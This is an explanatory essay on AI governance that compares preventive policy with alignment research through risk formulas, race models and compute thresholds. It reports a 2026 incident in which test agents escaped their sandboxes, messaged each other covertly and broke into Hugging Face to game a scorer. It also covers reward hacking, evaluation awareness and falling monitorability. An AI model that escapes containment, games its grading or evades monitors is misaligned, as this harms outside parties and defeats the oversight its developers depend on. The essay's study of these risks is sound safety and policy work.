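# Policies for preventing the building of unaligned advanced AI, and how they differ from alignment research

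## Two ways to lower the risk from unaligned AI

An unaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, in ways they would reject. Two kinds of work aim to lower the risk from such systems. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the intended goals and on checking whether they do. Preventive policy consists of laws, company commitments and agreements between states meant to lower the chance that anyone builds or releases an unaligned advanced system. Many people support both but disagree about how much each can achieve in the time available, and so about which policies governments should adopt first.

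Developers train an AI model using software that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs score well on examples and tasks. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and its maker is a frontier developer. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable successors; it is "full" when no human takes part. It would leave researchers and governments less time between generations of systems to notice mistakes.

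An aligned AI system is not necessarily safe. Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, gave a common definition in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021): a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do, and misaligned if it is not. An aligned system can still do damage by misreading an instruction or by faithfully serving a criminal. Alignment research therefore does not address some dangers of AI, while certain preventive policies, such as limits on who may hold a model's weights, also guard against misuse.

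Christiano worried about large numbers of misaligned AI systems, which he compared to bad employees. He imagined ten of them for every human, doing nearly all the important work and running most militaries. If people discovered the problem late, they might have no way to take the work back. He guessed, without offering a calculation, that alignment failures make the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, a figure that already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds.

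### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. In the benchmark it used, ExploitGym, an agent (a model that takes actions on a computer on its own) must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, under fewer safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found security holes in the server that supplied them with software packages. They used the server to leave one another messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data, all without human direction.

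Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve because of a fault the benchmark's makers had not noticed, but they soon worked out how to compute the flags anyway. They had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that an automated scorer would check how they obtained the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues to how that scorer worked. OpenAI had never installed the check, so the agents gained nothing from the effort.

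The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. Others refused, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical" in a passage that OpenAI published. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An unaligned system need not be malicious. These agents pursued a passing score by means that OpenAI would have forbidden. OpenAI traced part of the cause to a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The training had rewarded similar cheating, which became more frequent during the run.

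The counts are estimates. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, read most of them with AI tools that were often unreliable, and did not check OpenAI's separate report. But the two accounts agree on what happened, and a company has little reason to invent such a story about itself.

OpenAI responded with both alignment research and restraint. It began to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken, and it held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, so a preventive rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. A duty to monitor would also have been insufficient without a duty to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) listed several signs that the company had missed or had failed to act on.

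### Where each kind of work acts

A simple formula separates the two. Suppose that several projects might each build a dangerously capable system. Let bᵢ be the chance that project i builds one, and uᵢ the chance that this system turns out unaligned. If the projects' outcomes are independent of one another, the chance P of at least one dangerously capable, unaligned system is

P = 1 − (1 − b₁u₁)(1 − b₂u₂) … (1 − bₙuₙ)

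Each bracket is the chance that one project does not produce such a system. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that no project produces one, and subtracting from 1 gives the chance that at least one does. Alignment research lowers the u's, while preventive policy lowers the b's or permits building only where a developer has shown that u is low.

The table below uses five projects with b = 0.5 and u = 0.2, numbers invented only to show how the formula behaves. The middle column assumes independence. The right-hand column assumes the opposite extreme, in which all projects use the same methods and so share the same hidden flaw.

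| Situation | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Five projects, nothing changed | 41% | 19% |
| u halved in all five | 23% | 10% |
| u halved in two of the five | 34% | 18% |
| Only two projects remain, u unchanged | 19% | 15% |

In the middle column, halving every b would have the same effect as halving every u, since only their product matters. But the two approaches can differ in how many projects they affect. A new alignment method helps only in the projects that adopt it, and if two out of five do so, the risk falls from 41 to 34 percent. A policy that closes three projects lowers it to 19 percent without any technical progress. To match that through research alone, all five projects would have to lower u from 20 percent to about 8 percent. One careless project can also undo the work of the rest. If four projects reach perfect alignment and the fifth has a u of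 60 percent, the risk is still 30 percent.

None of this makes prevention the better choice, because the formula leaves out how difficult each option is. Closing three projects, some of them perhaps in rival states, could be far harder than publishing a method that everyone wants to use. The comparison also depends heavily on the assumption that projects fail independently. In the right-hand column, where a flaw affects either all projects or none, cutting their number from five to two lowers the chance of trouble only from 19 to 15 percent, whereas halving the shared u lowers it to 10. The total is lower in this column only because the failures coincide. When the flaw exists, two or three of the five projects will on average have built an unaligned system at the same time.

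Reality probably lies between the columns. Developers' u's are correlated because they read the same published research and share many tools, but they train different systems with different degrees of care. The b's are correlated too, since competition can make projects hurry when a rival speeds up. Within a single project, haste can raise both b and u. If a badly designed rule left only two projects, working in secret and with less care, and this raised their u to 0.5, the risk would be 44 percent, higher than with all five projects and no rule.

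The calculation also leaves out time. Suppose the two remaining projects release three generations of systems, and each generation carries the same independent 19 percent risk. The chance of at least one unaligned system is 47 percent. Cutting the number of projects postpones the danger, but the risk keeps accumulating unless someone lowers u or the remaining projects also stop.

### Three divisions of the problem

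An aligned AI system may take longer to build than an unaligned one, cost more or perform worse. This difference is called the alignment tax. The reference entry *Alignment tax* credits Christiano with distinguishing two ways of dealing with it. Researchers can reduce the tax, either by making existing algorithms easier to align or by speeding up work on algorithms they can already align. Others can get developers to build aligned systems despite the tax, either by persuading them one at a time or by arranging for a group to do so together.

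How much each approach can achieve depends on the size of the tax. In an introduction to the idea, markovial and Dakara describe the two limits. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. If it is total, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. Near that second limit, lowering the risk depends almost entirely on prevention. Christiano's dividing line does not quite match the one between u and b. A law that makes developers align their systems despite the tax is a policy, but it affects u because it changes how they build systems, and it may not change the number of projects.

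Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considers what a careful developer with careless rivals, or a careful government, could do. He compares the situation to a race through a minefield in which one explosion endangers every runner. His list of measures starts with alignment. It also includes threat assessment, which means measuring how dangerous systems are and demonstrating it to others; avoiding races, for example through deals or mergers between companies; and global monitoring, by which states would find and stop dangerous projects. He also wants developers to share safety findings widely but guard their model weights, and to use safe systems to defend against unsafe ones.

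Much of that list is preventive policy, but Karnofsky does not want careful developers simply to stop. Careless developers would then probably have the more powerful systems, and nobody would be able to contain them. When a careful project withdraws, the formula loses a small bᵢuᵢ and keeps the large ones, and it has no term for containment. He also doubts that easy alignment would be enough. Even if a safe system took only about 10 percent more effort than a dangerous one, he expects the situation to remain precarious, because so many projects might not make that effort.

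In the model that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith presents in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the aim is to keep each developer's capability frontier (the most powerful systems it has made so far) within its safety range (the most powerful systems it could make safely). He names three "security factors" that serve this aim. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the danger, and capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it.

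The flashlight matters because nobody knows the true value of u. A developer that believes its u is 0.02 when it is 0.2 won't do the research or accept the restraint. Carlsmith's safety progress is broader than alignment research, since it includes limiting what a misbehaving system can do. Better sandboxes at OpenAI would have counted as safety progress even if the agents' aims had stayed the same.

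Carlsmith's later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* discusses the third factor at length. (He works at Anthropic, a frontier developer, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) A developer can restrain itself without anyone else's consent, by using a lead over its rivals to do safety work or by leaving the race. But a lead is temporary, and the developers that stay in the race continue to create the same risk. Collective restraint can also cover those developers. Carlsmith thinks regulation is a natural way to achieve it within a single country, and that it is reasonable to legally bar a company from proceeding until a neutral third party has certified that the company meets clear safety standards. He expects collective restraint between countries to be much harder.

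Carlsmith's main argument against those who reject restraint is that they have no plan if alignment needs more time than unrestrained development allows. But he also disagrees with campaigners who would almost entirely abandon technical work, because extra time helps alignment only if someone uses it to learn how to make AI safe. The exception, which he mentions in a note to the earlier essay, is avoiding the problem by never building superintelligent agents. That would sacrifice some of the main benefits of such systems, but he would accept the loss if the alternative were losing control.

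### Evidence that serves both

The same research can serve both approaches because, as Carlsmith also observes, making a system safe is closely connected to knowing whether it is safe. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, while interpretability research studies the computations inside it. A developer can use the results to find and correct a fault, and a regulator could use them to decide whether a training run may continue. Both kinds of evidence are useful because, as Karnofsky points out, training that punishes bad behaviour may teach a system to hide it, so good behaviour under observation is weak evidence that it is safe.

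After the Hugging Face attack, for example, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. Alignment researchers need the first answer to train the next model better, while an authority would need the second to decide whether to let the developer resume.

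A regulator can use the formula to work out what such evidence is worth. Suppose a law requires every project to pass a test that stops a share d of the unaligned systems before they can do harm. Each product bᵢuᵢ then shrinks to bᵢuᵢ(1 − d). In the invented example with independent failures, a test with d = 0.5 lowers the risk from 41 to 23 percent. This is the same effect as halving u for every project, but it doesn't require anyone to learn how to build a better system.

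The gain lasts only as long as the test keeps working. A post on Anthropic's alignment science blog warns that repeatedly reusing the same tests in a trial-and-error approach creates selection pressure that undermines them. A developer that retrains a model until it passes may end up with one that is good at passing the test but still unaligned. If this lowers d to 0.2, the risk climbs back to 34 percent, which is a reason for a regulator to hold some tests that developers have never seen.

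## Why developers build systems they cannot show to be aligned

A developer that releases a more capable system than its rivals wins customers, investors and influence. If the system is unaligned, the harm also reaches the rivals, the public and countries that had no say in the project. Economists call harm that a decision imposes on outsiders an externality. A company that bears only part of the harm from an accident tends to spend too little on preventing it. In the formula for several projects, u, the chance that a project's system is unaligned, was a fixed number. In practice, developers partly choose it when they decide how long to test a system, which faults to correct and whether to release it anyway.

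Developers have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to a less careful one. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI says it is concerned that late-stage development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed, but thought an agreement to pause would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, read the exchange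 as a sign that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure two separate forces, the harm that developers leave out of their decisions and the race to be first. The model follows three developers through a period in which AI systems go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the future business of all three, but each weighs only its own loss, a third of the industry's. Each is also more likely to win a commercial prize if it arrives early.

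With both forces at work, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. It falls to 12 percent if the prize no longer depends on speed, and to 33 percent if the contest stays but each developer counts the whole industry's loss from its own research. If all three developers work at the single pace that maximises their joint profit, it falls to 6 percent. The forces reinforce each other, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives more weight to every advantage of speed. In this model, making developers pay for the harm they cause would therefore greatly reduce the risk without ending the race. Gan's figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce an assumed racing speed. Even the pace that gives 6 percent is chosen without counting losses to people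 outside the industry.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its system then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

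A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The largest possible gap in capability between two teams is μ, and the larger μ is, the less difference cutting corners makes. If μ is 10, capability can separate two teams by up to 10 points, while a team that drops every precaution gains only one.

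Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position. They are in a Nash equilibrium if they all choose the same safety level s and no team would gain by changing its level alone. Each of the n teams then wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε.

The team gains if it overtakes a rival that would otherwise have beaten it. This happens if its capability is less than ε below the strongest rival's, which has probability ε/μ however many rivals there are. Winning is worth s to the team on average, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking the rival is therefore worth se, and the expected gain is ε × se/μ.

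The team loses if it would have won anyway, which has chance 1/n. Its system is now less likely to succeed by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(ne)

When μ/(ne) exceeds 1, teams choose s = 1, the maximum safety level. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(ne) when μ is less than ne, and zero otherwise.

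With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose s = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Both outcomes are bad for the teams too. With two teams, each wins half the time and then avoids disaster half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.25. If both had chosen s = 1, each would still have won half the time, but the payoff would have been 0.5. Neither team can secure that outcome alone, because its rival gains by being less careful. Against a team that chooses s = 1, a team that lowers s to 0.9 wins about 60 percent of the time and raises its payoff to 0.54.

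Less enmity can remove the risk of disaster. With two teams and e = 0.4, the formula gives 1/(2 × 0.4) = 1.25, so both teams choose total safety. If five teams compete with the same enmity, s falls to 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for better-informed teams. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety s = x/(ne − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team's safety depends on its lead Δ over the second. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to Δ below the leader's, for a payoff of s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so at that level the second team gains nothing by cutting its safety to win. A narrow lead therefore results in low safety for the winner. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ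 = 1.

| Chance of disaster | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Five teams, e = 0.4 | 50% | 68% | 60% |

The danger is lowest in every row when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a result that surprised the authors. Which of the other two cases is safer depends on enmity and μ. Adding teams raises the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case, more teams make it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins.

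The result about information depends on this model's assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) varies how decisive a small lead is and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. It also finds that open knowledge of everyone's capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except when the race is highly decisive.

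### When cheaper safety lowers the risk

In the race model, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit, which is a fixed alignment tax. Research can lower the tax, sometimes perhaps to nothing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of models that reason in written steps, which perform better and are also easier to oversee. A lower tax reduces the total risk only if developers do not use the gain for more speed or power. Economists call using the gain this way risk compensation.

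A developer can respond this way even without rivals. *Notes on risk compensation* models a single lab that chooses a capability level C after others have done an amount S of safety work. The lab maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the value it gets if everyone survives, C + k, where k is how much better the lab considers life without the AI than a catastrophe. The discussion below the post includes a simple formula for the chance of survival, 1 − C²/S, that can be used to work out an example.

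When k = 1 and S = 1, the lab's best choice is C = 1/3, and the chance of survival is 89 percent. If outside researchers do five times as much safety work, so that S = 5, the lab's best choice rises to C = 1 and the chance of survival falls to 80 percent. The lab is better off because it has given up some safety for much more capability. If a rule had held C at 1/3, the same research would have raised the chance of survival to 98 percent. With k = 0 and no rule, the lab's increase in C cancels the benefit of the extra research, and the chance of survival stays at 67 percent however much safety work researchers do.

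The example depends on the lab having room to increase C. Aircraft caused more total harm once they became safe enough for people to use, because people had been unwilling to fly before. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. *Notes on risk compensation* predicts that this pattern is typical. Safety work at first leads people to do more of a dangerous activity, but once they are doing about as much of it as they would want to anyway, further work lowers the risk.

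In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a similar pattern in a race between two states. Each state's knowledge of a technology rises over time through three levels. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at a higher level of knowledge, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that reaches the third level can deploy safely. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e.

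In one of the paper's examples, e is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. The table shows what the states do as researchers make the most powerful versions safer. The first two columns follow the paper's account, and the last is calculated from the paper's parameters.

| Chance of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
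|---|---|---|
| 21% | Both wait, and deploy a weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version; both deploy their most powerful if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both always deploy their most powerful version | 17% |
| 8% | Both always deploy their most powerful version | 9% |

Cutting the danger of a deployment from 18 to 16 percent nearly doubles the total risk, because it removes the states' reason for caution. Researchers would have to reach about 8 or 9 percent to bring the total back to where it was. After that point every improvement helps, since the states have no caution left to give up. At higher enmity they abandon caution sooner, so safety research lowers the total over a wider range. (These are the safest equilibria of the model. States that expect the worst of each other can end up in more dangerous ones.)

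Safety research therefore lowers risk most reliably when developers are already reckless. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a related model by Trager and colleagues, explains this with a performance boundary, the point beyond which extra performance is prohibitively costly. A developer at the boundary cannot turn a safety gain into more performance, so the gain lowers the risk. A somewhat cautious developer is still below the boundary and can use a small safety gain to increase performance, so only large gains are sure to lower the risk. The group thinks a safety improvement is highly unlikely to raise total risk in practice, because this requires restrictive assumptions, but that competition can eliminate the benefit.

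Evidence from other fields also suggests that people usually offset only part of a safety improvement by taking more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously, but many later studies found little or no such effect. The evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can decide who wins. Frontier AI development resembles NASCAR more than ordinary driving, but nobody has measured how much AI developers offset safety improvements. In Gan's model, labs that benefit from more productive safety research respond by racing faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain and leaves alignment research with most of its value.

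A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* objected that AI developers were showing no meaningful restraint, so safety work could not make them less cautious. The author largely agreed about the present but thought there was a good chance this would change. It has changed somewhat since. OpenAI held back a training run after the Hugging Face attack, and better alignment methods might have let it start that run sooner. Whether the world would be safer as a result depends on how good the methods are and how much more dangerous the next system is. Risk compensation becomes a more serious concern as developers become more cautious.

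Developers are less likely to offset the safety gains from some kinds of research by taking more risk. These include work that makes systems already close to release safer without making much more dangerous ones look acceptable, and work whose benefits arrive long before anyone can build the more powerful system. Tests that reveal danger can increase caution, because they change what developers believe about the risk instead of making it less dangerous to take.

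### What the models leave out

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once, while real developers watch and respond to each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously adjust their speed while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Once the leading company passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and the risk can grow as the company moves further past it. Of racing and restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, and only restraint is when the risk is high. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

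Faster safety progress favours restraint in this model, which is the opposite of risk compensation. It lets companies that stay level with the threshold grow more quickly, so they give up less by holding back. But even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can, racing remains an equilibrium when the risk is low enough. Safety research can therefore reduce what companies lose by cooperating without leading them to cooperate.

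Information also has a different effect in an ongoing race. A company can use what it knows about a rival to see whether the rival has slowed and to respond, whereas a team that chooses only once can use it only to decide how much safety to give up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer delay before rivals see a company's internal progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because the company can build a lead in secret. Restraint also depends on trust. In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies race until disaster strikes if each thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop, even though two rational companies would each prefer to stop if the other did.

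Shared fear of a disaster may restrain a race if the companies can see and trust each other's restraint, but others doubt that fear is enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting so much that players race however large the catastrophe would be. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain market size companies race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them. The disagreement is partly about what one company's restraint can achieve. Stopping prevents the disaster if a rival will see it and stop as well, but if the rival will carry on regardless, the company that stops only gives up the reward for coming first.

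The simple race model also leaves out regulators and customers who punish failures. Customers give developers some reason to prevent faults, but mainly those that customers can notice and avoid. They have no such influence over models that a company keeps to itself, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Being first may also be less attractive than the race model assumes. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, shows that companies may delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experiments, but finds premature deployment more likely when companies use similar technology.

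The race model's most important omission may be uncertainty about s. Teams in the model know exactly how safe their systems are, whereas real developers can misjudge s just as they can misjudge u. Such mistakes can weaken or strengthen risk compensation. They strengthen it when developers overrate a new safety method and so give up more safety than the method provides.

### What policy can change

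Enmity has the most consistent effect of any variable in these models. Lowering it never raises the risk in either *Racing to the Precipice* or *Safety Not Guaranteed*. To lower it, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Such measures are probably easier between companies under one government than between rival states. However, Stafford and colleagues find that where enmity is low, safety research has to achieve more before it lowers the total risk, because the competitors are already careful.

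Fewer teams usually mean less risk. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly conclude that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. A government could reduce the number of developers by allowing mergers or restricting entry, but Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies. Risk also depends on the gap between competitors. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a capable state that is somewhat behind and badly wants to win can be more dangerous than one that has caught up, because it can compete only by deploying technology it does not yet understand. A policy that slows one competitor without stopping it might put it in this position.

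The evidence does not support a general rule for or against openness between developers. Publishing how close the race is can make it more dangerous if developers cannot agree on anything, but letting them verify that a rival has slowed can make agreement possible. Gan considers an extreme form of openness in which every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about capabilities. Nobody can then get ahead, and the developers slow to the pace they would have chosen together. The benefit would be smaller in practice because real publication comes late, leaves out some results and reaches competitors abroad.

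Research and law can both change how much a developer gives up by choosing safety over risk. Research reduces the sacrifice for anyone who chooses to be safe, and a law can penalize or forbid the unsafe choice. Suppose a regulator in the two-team race required s = 1. Both teams would lose the same amount of speed, so each would still win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.25. The teams have reason to welcome such a rule if it binds them both, as Hassabis and Amodei's answers suggest. The rule would also stop them from using later advances in alignment to take extra risks. But the regulator would need to be able to tell whether a team's s was 1, and the teams may not know this themselves.

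## What a rule can measure when alignment cannot be tested directly

A law against unaligned systems needs a test that separates them from aligned ones, and no accepted test exists. A regulator cannot usefully require a less than 1 percent chance that a system turns out unaligned if neither the regulator nor the developer can measure that chance. In practice, a rule has to rely on a substitute, such as the computing power a developer used, what a model can do, or the precautions the developer took. A developer can comply with a rule based on any of these and still build an unaligned system.

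### Why good behaviour in a test settles little

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra gave very different results. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag that a model could reach only by attacking a server outside its task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that server in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and that Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran Astra through a different simulation, in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions excluded the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

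A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that the rate of this awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. Newer models show more of it. Apollo found it in 41.1 percent of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports still more signs of awareness in the next version, according to extracts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. These rates cover only what a model writes down in its reasoning, so the true rates could be higher.

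A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual because it expects to be graded, or worse because it believes that nothing around it is real. The Institute could not tell how much Astra's attacks depended on its suspicion that the targets were simulated. Even if the suspicion did contribute, that would not be very reassuring, because in earlier incidents models from other developers had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before they overstepped their task.

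The value of a pass depends on d, the share of unaligned systems that the test catches. If aligned systems always pass, the chance that a system which passed is unaligned is

u(1 − d) / (1 − ud)

If a model has a 20 percent chance of being unaligned, and a test catches 90 percent of unaligned models and passes every aligned one, a pass lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If evaluation awareness cuts the detection rate to 20 percent, a pass lowers the chance only to about 17 percent. The developer can't tell from the pass alone which detection rate applies.

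Running more tests does not solve this. In one set of Apollo's runs, where the prompt explained the harm false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 attempts. By the usual statistical rule, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 20,000, or 150,000 cases in a billion runs. This limit applies only to runs that resemble the tested ones.

More realistic tests help somewhat. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and let each model take the final step. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gap remained when OpenAI dropped the runs in which either model mentioned a test. However, the monitor judged each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which is becoming less reliable as evidence.

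OpenAI acknowledged the problem when it released Astra on September 3, stating in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's "monitorability has decreased". Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. It could underperform on a test without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to. It can also do much more without any written reasoning, and the Institute's results suggest that the tasks it can do this way may be about ten times as long as before. Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

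Astra therefore behaved better than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's tests but gave monitors less evidence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

### Training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed it expects to achieve, and the running time. If 30,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second and achieve 40 percent of that for 100 days, the total is about 10^26 FLOP. Several laws apply only above a threshold of training compute. The developer normally calculates the total, though a company that rents out the chips could check it. Compute is a rough guide to the chance that a project builds a dangerously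 capable system, since larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, but it doesn't indicate how likely that system is to be unaligned.

The guide becomes less accurate as developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that needs C operations today needs C/gᵗ after t years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about 4 in early 2025. The table starts from a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

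| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in two years | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10^25 | 47 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 4 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |

A rate of six times a year is above Ho's range, but past averages may be a poor guide. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki considers it conceivable that AI systems will produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027.

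How much this erosion matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. A fixed threshold keeps covering the newest and most powerful models as long as frontier developers keep using more compute. But if the aim is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, the threshold misses more of them each year, because other developers can reproduce the ability with less compute. A regulator can lower the threshold to catch these models, but then it also covers many projects that pose no unusual danger.

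Changes in training have also weakened the link between compute and capability. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever led to success. A law can count the compute for both stages, but an operation in one may add far more capability than an operation in the other. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary use of the model. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, in which case most of the compute behind the small model's abilities appears in the large model's total.

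Total training compute does not include the compute used when a model runs. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations for each token, a word or piece of a word. If it reasons for a million tokens instead of ten thousand, it uses a hundred times as much compute and may solve much harder problems, with no change in its training compute.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute should serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, and should not by itself determine which precautions a developer must take. This answers many of the objections to the measure. A crude filter can spare small developers the cost of a full assessment, and it can be applied before the system exists, when other evidence is scarce. But it must miss few dangerous projects. In the invented example of five independent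 projects, a test that catches half of the unaligned systems leaves a risk of 23 percent if all five take it, but 31 percent if two fall below the threshold and skip it. A sensible rule would therefore also let a regulator assess smaller models that show dangerous abilities.

### Capability thresholds

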